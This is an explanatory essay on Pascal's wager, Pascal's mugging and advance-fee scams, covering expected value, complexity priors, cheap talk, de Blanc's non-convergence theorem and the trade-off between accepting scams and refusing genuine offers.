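# Pascalian offers as scams: how to refuse manipulative high-stakes offers without refusing the genuine ones

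## Pascal's wager, Pascal's mugging and the advance-fee scam

In a Pascalian offer, someone asks for a small stake now and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of the offer being honest seems to justify accepting it. The name comes from Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, who argued that a sensible gambler would bet on God. Philosophers mostly discuss such offers through a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger with no evidence persuades people to hand over money by promising an enormous reward. The advance-fee scam is a similar offer from everyday life, in which an email tells someone that they have inherited money and need only pay a small sum to release it. Deciding how to respond to these offers is partly a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and partly one in epistemology,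 the study of what to believe, because the decision depends heavily on how far to trust someone who gains from being believed.

### Expected value

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* uses a coin game as an example. A player pays $1 and gets $3 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so she either gains $2 or loses $1. The expected value of playing is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2), or 50 cents, compared with zero for not playing. On the standard theory of rational choice, she should play. If the prize were $2, the expected value of playing would also be zero, and either choice would be permissible.

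The same calculation applies to offers. Someone who pays a stake *c* for a promised reward *Y* gives up *c* for certain and gains *Y* with probability *p*, the probability that the offer is honest. The expected value of paying is therefore *pY* − *c*, which is positive whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*Y*. If the stake is $5 and the promised reward is $5 million, *p* only has to be above one in a million. But the person making the offer chooses *Y*, so he can make the required probability as low as he likes by promising more.

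Money is a poor measure of how much an offer is worth to someone, since most people would get less out of a second million than out of the first. Decision theorists therefore use utility, a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The muggers in the thought experiments tend to promise lives or happy days because, on some views, each additional one is worth as much as the last.

### Where the probability comes from

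A claim's prior probability is its probability before one considers the evidence at hand. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose one lottery notice in 1,000 is genuine, and a woman's notice has the serial number of a ticket she bought. Every genuine notice would have the recipient's ticket number, and so would one fake in fifty, because some scammers have stolen a customer list. The likelihood ratio is 50, so the odds that hers is genuine rise from 1:999 to 50:999, or roughly one chance in 21. The number is strong evidence, but she should still expect a fake. A sincere tone would be almost no evidence if liars manage one about as often as honest people do.

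Lottery notices are common enough that somebody could in principle count the genuine ones, but no such statistics exist for people who claim to be wizards. For claims like these, some theorists use a complexity prior, which halves a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra bit (a one or zero) in the shortest computer program that fully specifies it. The best-known example is Solomonoff induction, a formal theory of learning from evidence. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky explains that a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts with a penalty factor of 2⁻²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, and needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,048,576 to 1 to reach about even odds. This is less harsh than it sounds, since anyone who flips a coin 20 times and writes down the results rightly believes in a sequence that had a million-to-one chance against it beforehand.

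Program length can differ greatly from length in English. "Thor did it" is a short explanation of lightning, but a program that simulates a thunder god's mind would be longer than one that simulates Maxwell's equations. A stranger's claim to magic powers incurs a similar penalty, and one might hope that the penalty would be large enough to justify refusing his offer.

### The wager

Pascal left the *Pensées*, the book that contains his wager, as a set of unfinished notes, and scholars find several distinct arguments in the passage on the wager. The standard argument fits in a table, where ∞ is the value of salvation and *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ are any finite values.

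| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₁ |
| Wager against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |

If *p* is the probability that God exists, wagering for God has the expected value ∞ × *p* + *f*₁ × (1 − *p*). This is infinite for every *p* above zero, however small, whereas wagering against God has a finite expected value.

The most familiar objection to Pascal's wager is that its decision table leaves out other gods, who might reward other beliefs. The same reasoning would recommend each of those beliefs in turn. Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could argue just as well this way.

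The philosophers Duff and Hájek found a different flaw, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out. Someone who flips a coin, wagering for God on heads and against God on tails, has the same expected value as a believer, because half of infinity is still infinity. So does a man who ignores the argument and goes out for a hamburger, provided there is some chance that he will end up a believer anyway. This flaw depends on an infinite prize, but Pascal's mugging shows that reasoning by expected value can also go wrong when the prizes are finite.

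### The mugging of 2007

The original version is Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), posted on the blog Overcoming Bias. In it, a stranger demands five dollars. He claims that our world is a computer simulation and that, unless he gets the money, he will use magic powers from outside it to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

The arrows are a notation devised by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below. Writing that number out in ordinary digits would take far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the known universe. The stranger's number, 3↑↑↑↑3, is larger still, because the fourth arrow repeats the three-arrow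 operation.

A very short program can nevertheless compute 3↑↑↑↑3, so the complexity prior doesn't make the stranger's claim improbable enough to offset the stakes. The prior depends on the length of the program, not the size of its output. Adding an arrow lengthens the description by a few bits, which divides the probability by a modest number but multiplies the people at stake by an unimaginably large factor. Yudkowsky grants that the stranger's claimed powers are far more complicated than the English words suggest, so their prior probability is very small. He gives the example of a fraction written as a decimal point, as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and a 1. Multiplying that fraction by 3↑↑↑↑3 still gives more or less 3↑↑↑↑3.

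A reward generally needs at least two stacked exponentiations to outweigh a prior that shrinks exponentially with the length of the description. In the 2013 essay, Yudkowsky considers a mugger who offers to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. A full description of the mugger's story would have to include the physics of the higher universe and the state of mind that led him to make the offer, so it would plausibly run to more than 332 bits. Since 2⁻³³² is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the prior cancels the reward. If he instead offers a googolplex lives, or 10 to the power of a googol, the same defence would require a description about a googol bits long, but he has conveyed the idea in a sentence or two.

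Most people would laugh and walk on. In 2007 Yudkowsky worried about an artificial intelligence that strictly followed the complexity prior, because its behaviour would depend on tiny differences between tiny probabilities. He had no solution. He wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, and he wondered whether his reluctance was an instinct against exploitation by arguments that "anyone could make". That suggestion is an early form of the idea that we should respond to the mugger as we would to a con man.

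### Bostrom's alley

Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a three-page dialogue for the journal *Analysis*, without the arrows or computer programs. In Bostrom (2009), *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger stops Pascal in a dark alley but has forgotten his gun, so he proposes a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will bring back double its contents tomorrow. Pascal declines, and declines again at ten times the contents. When asked how likely a stranger is to keep such a promise, he suggests 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, which at those odds gives an expected two livres for every one handed over.

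Pascal has a good answer. He says there may be a 1-in-1,000 chance that he will see 100 livres tomorrow in return for the 10 in his wallet, but the chance of seeing 20,000 is much lower, and he doubts that the man has that much money. The probability of payment falls as the promised sum grows, so the mugger cannot reuse an estimate Pascal gave for a smaller sum.

The mugger's next move is meant to get round this. He claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, with magic that can produce any finite amount of money or happiness. Pascal puts the chance that he has such powers at one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵). The mugger then asks how likely it is that he has the powers and will also use them to keep any promise he might make, however extravagant, and Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger names his price and his reward only after Pascal has given this figure. The 10 livres he wants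 are worth one happy day to Pascal, so 10 quadrillion happy days would make a fair bet, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's expected return is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶, or 100 happy days, in exchange for a wallet worth one. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and gives up the wallet.

The mugging works mainly because of the order of events. Pascal commits himself to a single probability for every possible promise, and the mugger picks the promise afterwards. Had Pascal said one in a trillion trillion, the mugger could have added zeros to the promise. Yudkowsky later complained that Bostrom's figures are too small for the problem he had in mind, since he would put the chance that a random person is a "Matrix Lord" below 1 in 10¹⁸. He seems right about the figures, but a mugger who hears the probability first can still choose a promise large enough to outweigh it.

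Pascal also has excellent evidence that the man is a crook, since the man tried to rob him a minute earlier. Pascal even tells him that his conduct has not inspired confidence. He pays the man after taking all this into account in his probability of one in 10 quadrillion.

### The advance-fee scam

Without the Seventh Dimension, the deal in the alley is a common crime called an advance fee scheme. The FBI's *Common Fraud Schemes* describes it as a scheme in which the victim pays money expecting something more valuable, such as a loan, a contract, an investment or a gift, and then gets little or nothing. It is also called the 419 scam or the Nigerian scam. *Advanced Fee Fraud*, a public warning page from Montgomery County, Maryland, lists the usual stories as a lottery win, an inheritance or a lucrative business opportunity.

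According to the Washington State Department of Financial Institutions, a scammer who has received one payment often comes back for more and blames unexpected complications. The standard pretexts are taxes, legal costs and processing. The regulator's warning signs include contact out of the blue, pressure to act quickly and pressure to keep the matter secret. Bostrom's mugger shows the first two. He approaches a stranger at night, and he suddenly has an appointment in another dimension and must have the wallet at once. He also brings up grateful orphans when the arithmetic alone has not persuaded his target.

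The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3 (2026), received 7,762 complaints about advance-fee fraud in 2025, with losses of $155,910,852, or about $20,000 per complaint. It received another 5,623 complaints about lottery, sweepstakes and inheritance fraud, which it counts separately. A few very large losses may account for much of the advance-fee average, but the average fits the regulator's account of repeated fees. It also suggests that *c* in the formula *pY* − *c* should include everything the agent is likely to hand over before he stops, and the sum in the first email may be a small part of that.

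Pascal's mugging resembles an advance-fee scam, but the victims pay for different reasons. Someone who pays to release an inheritance presumably believes the story, or half believes it. If he learned the true odds, he would in most cases keep his money, since an inheritance of a few million cannot make up for a one-in-a-billion chance. Bostrom's Pascal already thinks the mugger's promise is almost certainly false, but he pays because he multiplies the tiny probability by an enormous payoff. In both cases, the person who wants the money invents the promise that is supposed to justify handing it over. Nick Szabo's phrase "Pascal's scams" plays on this resemblance.

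### What counts as a Pascalian offer

The definition at the start requires that somebody make the offer and either receive the stake or direct where it goes. The stake must come first and the reward later, if at all. The reward must be so large that *pY* appears to exceed *c* even though *p* is tiny. The offer doesn't have to be false, so a wizard who really could save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and said so, would also be making a Pascalian offer.

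Pascal's own wager is not a scam, because nobody in the argument makes up a promise in order to collect a stake. A more general problem, which Yudkowsky says he failed to make clear in 2007, also involves no scammer. An agent who calculates the expected value of any action by summing over every hypothesis, weighted by the complexity prior, will meet hypotheses whose stakes grow faster than their weights shrink. The sum then never settles on a value, even if nobody has made the agent an offer. A solution to Pascalian offers that relies on the dishonesty of muggers therefore does not solve this problem.

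Pascal's mugging can use a threat instead of an offer. In Yudkowsky's 2007 story, the stranger threatened to kill people, and in his 2013 retelling, the stranger offered to save lives. The expected-value arithmetic is nearly the same in both, but people have less reason to threaten someone who is known never to give in to threats, and offers have no exact counterpart to this deterrent.

People most often confuse Pascal's muggings with proposals that have high stakes but not especially low probabilities. Yudkowsky complains that people came to use his phrase for the feeling of being mugged that some of them get from any high-stakes charitable appeal, whatever its chance of success, and he regrets inventing it. The essay *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* makes the same complaint about responses to an argument about insects. It argues that anyone who gives even a 10% chance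 to insects feeling intense pain should accept that insects account for nearly all the expected intense pain in the world, because there are about 10¹⁸ of them. Many readers dismissed this as a Pascal's mugging. The essay answers that if one may ignore a 10% risk, Russian roulette is fine as long as the gun has more than ten chambers. It suggests that anyone who uses the label to dismiss a risk above about 1 in 10,000 should think again. It doesn't derive that figure, and one could defend a higher or lower one, but 10% is far above the probabilities in a mugging. One can reject the argument about insects by disputing the 10%, but calling it a mugging does not refute it.

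### Two ways to be wrong

An agent who faces a Pascalian offer can pay or refuse, and the offer can be genuine or a scam.

| | The offer is genuine | The offer is a scam |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | gains *Y* − *c* | loses *c* (false acceptance) |
| Refuse | forgoes *Y* − *c* (false refusal) | loses nothing |

False acceptance means paying a scammer, and false refusal means turning down a genuine offer. The two errors differ in size, and false refusal is harder to notice. Someone who pays a scammer usually finds out, but someone who turns down a genuine offer may never learn what it was worth.

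Readers argued about these errors in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. One said that nobody can presume a speaker is honest when the incentive to lie is so blatant, and that a number too big to check is either overwhelming force or a bluff that one should ignore. Another answered that being 99.9% certain of a lie is nowhere near enough when the number is this large. The first replied that if he reasoned like that, anyone could control him with a few unfounded assertions and a big enough number.

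Each of them has a point, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Imagine 1,000 offers, one of them genuine, each with a stake of $100 and a promised reward of $50,000. An agent who pays them all spends $100,000 and gets $50,000 back, so she would do better to refuse them all. If the promised reward is $500,000, paying them all earns her $400,000. Refusing them all would still avoid 999 false acceptances, but the one false refusal would outweigh them. However, a scammer can type the larger figure as easily as the smaller one. Once scammers learn that somebody pays at $500,000, more of them will write to her, and the genuine offer may soon be one in 10,000. Paying them all would then lose her $500,000. Refusing everything would prevent that loss, but it would also guarantee that she misses the genuine offer. She needs a rule that keeps both errors rare, even after the people who write the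 offers have worked out what the rule is.

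## Does the size of the reward matter once an offer looks like a scam?

The simplest rule would be to stop listening as soon as an offer looks like a scam. One reader in the discussion under *Pascal's Muggle* defended this rule, arguing that the size of the promised reward makes no difference. The reader noted that nobody asked for the mugger's offer, that the victim will have no redress if anything goes wrong, and that the mugger can take the money without handing over anything the victim could check. On this view, those facts are enough to refuse, and a decision procedure that needs a special correction for enormous rewards is flawed. If the mugger does an impressive magic trick, the victim might tip him for the show but still shouldn't expect the reward.

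The reader compared such an offer to an email from a Nigerian prince who wants $5 in advance. People who delete such emails don't first check how many millions the prince is offering. Another participant said more bluntly that a made-up number doesn't enter the calculation.

### The two-move game

This argument rests on a small game in which the agent moves first and either pays the stake *c* or refuses. If she pays, the offerer either delivers the promised reward *Y* or keeps the money. In the table, *k* is what it costs him to deliver.

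| What happens | The agent gets | The offerer gets |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses | 0 | 0 |
| She pays and he keeps the money | −*c* | *c* |
| She pays and he delivers | *Y* − *c* | *c* − *k* |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, starting from the last move. At the second move, the offerer gets *c* if he keeps the money and *c* − *k* if he delivers, so he keeps it if delivering costs him anything. The agent can foresee this, so she is choosing between losing *c* and losing nothing, and she refuses. *Y* appears only in the bottom row, which the offerer never chooses, so he gains nothing by raising his promise from a million to a googolplex.

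This seems right for the prince, since *k* is roughly the fortune he would have to give up. It is less clear for a mugger with magic powers. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger only has to press a green button to save a googolplex lives, and he says this is easy for him. He also has a motive to press it, since he wants to use a video of the encounter to make a point at a decision theory conference. If *k* is zero, the offerer has no reason to prefer either move. If he gains from delivering, *k* is negative and he delivers. An agent has good reason to distrust what a mugger says about his motives, but the backward induction assumes that she knows them.

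### Adding an honest offerer

One reply to the scam argument is that "obviously not going to pay out" is an approximation, because there is a very slim chance that the stranger lives by a code of honesty and will keep his promise, whatever the consequences for him.

The game can allow for this by having two types of offerer. The agent has met the honest type, who always delivers, with probability *p*, and the dishonest type, who never does, with probability 1 − *p*. The expected value of paying is then *p*(*Y* − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(−*c*), which simplifies to *pY* − *c*. This is the formula from the ordinary calculation, so the expected value depends on *Y* again. The game correctly predicts what a dishonest offerer will do, but the agent also needs to know how likely she is to be facing one, and the game assumes a value for *p* rather than deriving it.

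A large enough promise therefore makes paying look worthwhile again. The agent could avoid this by setting *p* to exactly zero, but then no evidence could change her mind, even if she watched the prince pay everyone else on her street.

The honest type must be one who delivers the reward only if he is paid. Another participant, writing as a Matrix Lord, pointed out that such a being may press the button or not on a whim, regardless of who gives him five dollars. If he would have saved the people anyway, the agent's money achieved nothing. So *p* should be the probability that paying brings about a reward that refusing would not. This is smaller than the probability that a Matrix Lord is standing in the alley, but still not zero.

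### How fast the probability has to fall

So far *p* has been one number for every promise. Someone in the discussion asked what would happen if the probability of a scam depended on the amount offered. Write *p*(*Y*) for the probability that a promise of size *Y* is honest. Paying then has the expected value *p*(*Y*)*Y* − *c*, so refusing is right at every *Y* only if *p*(*Y*)*Y* stays below *c* however large *Y* gets. (If it equals *c*, either choice is permissible.)

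The table gives the expected return *p*(*Y*)*Y* on a $5 stake under three assumptions about *p*.

| Promised reward | *p* fixed at one in a billion | *p* = 1/*Y* | *p* = 1/*Y*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0.000001 | $1 | $0.001 |
| $5 billion | $5 | $1 | $0.0000000002 |
| $1 trillion | $1,000 | $1 | $0.000000000001 |

With a fixed *p*, the agent breaks even at $5 billion and pays for anything larger, which is how Bostrom's Pascal lost his wallet.

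With *p* = 1/*Y*, every promise has an expected value of exactly $1, so paying $5 for it loses $4. That protects her from this mugger, but not from one who asks for fifty cents. She would pay him no matter how much he promised, and she would pay him again the next day. *Pascal's Muggle* has a similar scene. A man assigns a probability of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3 to the mugger's saving 3↑↑↑3 people, so $5 would buy one expected life. He thinks he can save lives for less elsewhere, so he haggles. The mugger agrees to save 3↑↑↑3/500 people for a penny. The man considers this 500 times more probable, so he pays the penny and still gets one expected life.

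With *p* = 1/*Y*², exaggerating the promised reward lowers the offer's expected value. Even if the mugger asks for only a penny, the offer is not worth accepting when the promise exceeds $100.

The agent's probability that the mugger is honest has to fall at least as fast as 1/*Y* as the promised reward *Y* grows. If it falls more slowly, the mugger can eventually get her to pay by promising more. Suppose she puts the probability at one in a million divided by the square root of *Y*. At $25 trillion, the probability is only one in five trillion, but the expected return is $5, and she will accept any larger offer.

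The participants in the discussion saw that a probability that fell fast enough as the reward grew would solve the problem. One noted that people on the site usually assume a complexity prior, under which the probability falls too slowly. The person who had raised the idea couldn't think of a reason why it should fall faster. Some reasons do exist, such as the rarity of people who can affect so many others, but they don't follow from the offer looking like a scam.

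### Cheap talk

Recognising a scam does affect the probability in one way, by changing how much weight the agent gives the mugger's words. Economists call a message cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. In the standard analysis, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), one person knows something, a second person has to act on it, and the two want somewhat different actions.

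Their main example, put in dollars, has a department head who knows how much money his department needs and a finance director who knows only that any amount from zero to $100,000 is equally likely. She wants to give him exactly what the department needs, and he wants $10,000 more than that. Each one's dissatisfaction is proportional to the square of the gap between the amount she gives and the amount he or she wants. If she believed exact figures, he would add $10,000 to every one, so she can't believe them. The most he can credibly tell her is whether the need is below or above $30,000. She then gives him $15,000 if it is below and $65,000 if it is above. A head who needs exactly $30,000 would like $40,000, which is equally far from both amounts, so a head who needs less or more than $30,000 gains nothing by lying about which side he is on. If the head wanted at least $25,000 extra, nothing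 he could say would tell her anything about the need.

Talk is therefore informative to the extent that the speaker's and listener's interests overlap. If a friend phones to invite you to dinner because she is roasting a turkey, she has nothing to gain by inventing the turkey. Her word alone might raise the probability that there is a turkey in her oven from 1% to 90%, a likelihood ratio of nearly 900.

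Honest and dishonest muggers both want the wallet. If some phrase made people more willing to pay, liars would learn to use it until they were as likely to say it as honest offerers. The phrase would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so hearing it would not change the odds that the offer is genuine. The same applies to the promised number, since it is also just part of what the mugger says.

The way someone makes an offer can also be evidence against it. Suppose one person out of seven billion holds a ten-word passkey that can destroy a certain machine. A man claims to be that person and demands $20 from the machine's owner, but refuses to give any proof. The real keyholder could easily reveal a word or two, so he is less likely than an impostor to demand money without proof. The owner should therefore think the man less likely to have the key than before he spoke.

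I think the scam argument is broadly right about the mugger's words. They give the agent no good reason to raise her probability of getting the reward. But she still has to multiply the probability she had before he spoke by *Y*.

The cheap-talk argument also depends on how close the likelihood ratio is to 1. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky discusses a different attempt to neutralise the mugger, which holds that the chance of his saving 3↑↑↑3 people cancels out the chance of his killing that many. Yudkowsky answers that nothing in mathematics requires the two to balance. Even if they did balance beforehand, a man who says he will save people is surely not *exactly* as likely to say so under both hypotheses, to the enormous number of decimal places needed at these stakes. Cheap talk has the same weakness. If the prior is 10⁻³⁰ and the likelihood ratio differs from 1 by only 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the words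 shift the probability by about 10⁻¹³⁰. Multiplied by 3↑↑↑3, even that shift outweighs everything else the agent cares about, and she can't be confident of its direction.

### The same problem without a mugger

A reader called Kindly found a gap in this argument, which may seem to give the mugger his power back. Commenting on *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Kindly observed that everyone can already assign some probability to a stranger torturing vast numbers of people in another universe, and asked whether a few "cheap and familiar statements" really change that probability much. The reply was that the change doesn't have to be large by ordinary standards, since one part in a googolplex is enough when the stakes are 3↑↑↑3. Kindly answered that such a small change affects the agent's decision only if the agent's probabilities were already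 balanced to within one part in a googolplex.

Kindly points out that anyone who is vulnerable to the mugging can mug themselves without help. Before anyone approaches her, the agent assigns some probability to saving 3↑↑↑3 people by giving five dollars to a stranger, and some probability to saving them by keeping it. The two probabilities are almost certainly unequal. If they differ at all, the difference times 3↑↑↑3 already dominates her decision, so the mugger's speech hardly matters.

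Another participant in the same discussion illustrated this with cookie jars. The existence of monotheistic religions is weak evidence for an omnipotent god who tortures people forever if they steal from the cookie jar. A powerful agent probably wouldn't need to destroy all cookie jars, because nothing suggests that this hypothesis would dominate its calculations, but some similar hypothesis would. The participant suspected that the original story misleads people because a mugger triggers their evolved resistance to being cheated. The cookie jar example has no mugger to resist, but its arithmetic is just as bad.

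Yudkowsky meant the mugger to illustrate this general problem. In *Pascal's Muggle*, he explains why it affects decisions but not beliefs. To predict what it will see next, an agent averages the predictions of all its hypotheses, giving the complicated ones tiny weights. No hypothesis can assign an observation a probability above 1, so adding more complicated ones barely changes the average. Utilities have no upper limit, so complicated hypotheses can dominate an expected utility calculation despite their tiny weights.

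Suppose the first hypothesis has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. If no utility exceeds 1, the weighted sum can never exceed 1. If the utilities are instead 2, 4, 8 and so on, every hypothesis contributes exactly 1 and the sum grows without limit. If they are −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, the running total goes −1.5, 0.75, −2.625, 2.4375, −5.16, and swings more and more widely. In that last case the action has no expected value, not even an infinite one, so an agent that compares actions by their expected values can't compare this one with any other.

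### De Blanc's theorem

The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that this happens very widely, not only with a badly chosen prior or an eccentric set of values. In his model, an agent enters a number into an unknown environment and gets a number back, and its utility depends on the number it gets. The agent has tried a few inputs and is considering a new one. His theorem has three conditions.

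- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits what it has seen so far, where a rule is computable if some program can carry it out.
- The probabilities may shrink as the programs get longer, but not faster than some rate that is itself computable.
- The utilities are unbounded, and they grow at least as fast as some unbounded computable function.

If all three hold, the expected utility of the new input does not converge. So for an agent with such a prior, a computable utility function gives convergent expected utilities only if it is bounded.

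The proof lists all programs in order and defines *B*(*n*) as the largest number that any of the first *n* programs returns for the new input. *B* resembles the "busy beaver" numbers of computer science, which record how much a program of a given size can produce before it stops. *B* exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Arrow notation is computable, so *B* eventually far exceeds even 3↑↑↑↑3. The second condition gives the agent's probabilities a computable lower bound, so 1 divided by the probability has a computable upper bound. *B* exceeds that upper bound infinitely often. Each time, de Blanc builds a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has observed and offers at least that much utility, positive or negative. Its probability times its utility then has a size of at least 1. A series with infinitely many terms of that size cannot converge.

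Evidence that the stranger is a crook doesn't rule out the hypotheses in the proof, because they fit all the evidence so far. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result from single inputs to whole policies, meaning complete plans for how to act in every situation. If utility has no upper limit (in a suitably computable sense), the expected utility of any policy is either undefined or infinite. If it has no lower limit either, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. "Refuse everyone who looks like a scammer" and "pay everyone" are both policies, so the agent can't use expected utility to choose between them.

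A commenter on *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* described an informal version of this problem, noting that an agent who takes the mugger's 3↑↑↑3 seriously must also consider the chance of bargaining for more, and the chance that another mugger around the corner will offer 4↑↑↑4 for her last five dollars. Each possibility introduces a larger one, so the sum never ends.

One could avoid the theorem's conclusion by rejecting one of its conditions. In another LessWrong discussion, *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?*, one participant claimed to have a counterexample to the theorem, but he had chosen for himself which worlds were possible. The reply was that de Blanc's first condition rules this out, because every computable rule that fits the evidence must get some probability. Someone also called the second condition a "weird constraint" because it requires a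 number for every program, even one that may run forever and never amount to a hypothesis.

That complaint matters for how *p* depends on *Y*. Suppose the agent takes an ordinary complexity prior and divides each hypothesis's probability by the size of the utility it promises. No term in her sum can then exceed its original weight, so the sum converges. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply to her because she violates its second condition. To compute a floor for her probabilities, she would need an upper limit on what every program might return, and no program can compute one. A prior that falls in proportion to the promised utility also keeps *p*(*Y*)*Y* from growing in the alley. None of this settles whether anyone is entitled to such a prior.

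De Blanc writes that the agent could also avoid the problem by considering fewer hypotheses or by having a utility function that no program can compute. He suggests that the simplest remedy may be a bounded utility function. He is also uneasy about his assumption that utility depends on the agent's perceptions, which he compares to supposing that a person cares about his perception of his family and not about his family. LessWrong's wiki entry *Pascal's Mugging* warns that people sometimes read the theorem as proof that no agent with unbounded utilities can be consistent, which nobody has shown. The entry adds that the result could equally be taken as an argument against using Solomonoff induction to set the prior.

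An agent who recognises a scam can disregard what the mugger says, including the number. She is then left with roughly her prior beliefs about the effects of giving $5 to a stranger. If the reward is money, this is nearly always enough. Hardly anyone could pay her $5 billion, and someone who could would have little use for her $5, so she can delete an email making such an offer without reading the figure. If the reward is 3↑↑↑3 lives, expected value justifies refusing only if her prior probability of a reward falls quickly enough as the reward grows, and she can't learn whether it does from how much he resembles a con man.

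## What is lost by refusing everything that looks like a scam

Some genuine offers come unsolicited from strangers and promise far more than anyone would expect. An agent who refuses every offer that looks like a scam turns these down too. Whether that loss matters depends on how rare such offers are and how much each one is worth.

### When to accept a doubtful offer

As before, paying is worthwhile when *p* exceeds *c*/*Y*. If *B* is the net gain from a genuine offer, or *Y* − *c*, then *Y* equals *B* + *c* and the condition becomes

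*p* > *c*/(*B* + *c*).

An agent loses *c* if she accepts a scam and *B* if she refuses a genuine offer. If the two losses are equal, she should accept any offer that is more likely genuine than not. If *B* is 99 times as large as *c*, she should accept any offer with more than a 1% chance of being genuine.

Suppose one offer in 10,000 is genuine and every offer has a stake of $100. A suspicious feature, such as pressure to reply quickly, appears in 95% of scams and 40% of genuine offers. A million offers would then divide as follows.

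| | Genuine offers | Scams | Scams per genuine offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the feature | 40 | 949,905 | about 23,700 |
| Without the feature | 60 | 49,995 | about 830 |

An agent who refuses every offer with the feature loses 40 of the 100 genuine ones. To get those 40, she would have to pay $100 to each of 949,905 scammers, or about $95 million in all. She would break even only if each of the 40 brought her a net gain of about $2.4 million, so she is right to refuse if they would bring her less.

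Offers without the feature are mostly scams too, and they are worth accepting only if *B* exceeds about $83,000. So the feature should affect her decision only when *B* is between about $83,000 and $2.4 million. Below that range she should refuse every offer, and above it she should accept every offer.

### Sensitivity and bias

In signal detection theory, someone might refuse many genuine offers for either of two reasons. She may be bad at telling genuine offers from scams (low sensitivity), or she may need little suspicion before she says no (a strong bias towards refusing). A strong bias is correct when scams are common and genuine offers are worth little.

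Suppose the agent gives every offer a suspicion score and refuses those above a cut-off. Scams score higher on average than genuine offers, but the two sets of scores overlap. If both sets follow bell curves of the same width, her sensitivity (*d*′) is the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations. Her bias is the position of the cut-off.

Refusing 95% of scams and 40% of genuine offers corresponds to a sensitivity (*d*′) of about 1.9. If she keeps that sensitivity and moves the cut-off, both percentages rise or fall together. The table gives her net result from a million offers at three possible cut-offs, with the same $100 stake and one genuine offer in 10,000.

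| Genuine offers refused | Scams refused | Net result if *B* = $100,000 | Net result if *B* = $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | −$17.9 million | $63.1 million |
| 40% | 95% | $1.0 million | $55.0 million |
| 80% | 99.7% | $1.7 million | $19.7 million |

When a genuine offer is worth $100,000, she earns the most with the strictest of the three cut-offs, even though she turns down 80% of the genuine offers. At $1 million, she earns the most with the most lenient one, even though she pays more than a quarter of the scammers.

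Greater sensitivity would help her in both cases. If her sensitivity (*d*′) were 3, she could refuse 95% of scams and lose only 9% of genuine offers. Training people to spot fraud might increase their sensitivity, or it might only make them refuse more offers of every kind.

### How a larger promise lowers the threshold

The threshold *c*/(*B* + *c*) falls as *B* rises, which is why muggers promise so much. With a stake of $100, the threshold is 1 in 11 for a net gain of $1,000, about 1 in 10,000 for $1 million, and about 1 in 10 billion for $1 trillion.

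A suspicious feature can justify refusing a very large promise only if it is extremely reliable. Suppose the promise is $1 trillion and one such offer in 10,000 is genuine. To justify refusing, the feature would have to lower that probability to 1 in 10 billion, so it would have to be a million times more common among scams than among genuine offers. Even if every scam had it, no more than one genuine offer in a million could have it. The feature in the example was only 2.4 times more common among scams. For a promise of a googolplex lives, no observable feature would be reliable enough, so the case for refusing would have to rest on genuine offers becoming rarer as promises grow.

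Leniency also has a practical drawback. A woman who gets ten offers a year and pays $100 for each would wait 1,000 years on average for a genuine one. If each genuine offer is worth more than $1 million, her expected value is positive. But over fifty years she would spend $50,000 and have about a 95% chance of getting nothing.

### Phantom costs

As offers improve, most people become more willing to accept them only up to a point. *Too good to be true* (Vonasch, 2024) describes ten preregistered experiments that Vonasch and his colleagues ran with 4,205 people in the United States and Iran. In each experiment, people had to accept or reject an offer and then explain their choice. Vonasch uses the term "phantom costs" for the hidden drawbacks that people imagine when an offer seems too generous.

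In the first experiment, described in Young (2024), *Overly good deals put us off*, an investigator approached strangers on a university campus with a box of chocolate chip cookies and said that he and his friends had some left over. He offered some people a free cookie and others $2 to eat one. According to Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024), *Too good to be true*, 39.4% accepted the free cookie and 20.5% accepted the cookie with $2, though Young gives the second figure as 23%. In an online version, the rates were 55.2% and 34.6%. Some people thought somebody might have poisoned the cookies or spat on them. Others expected to owe the man a favour.

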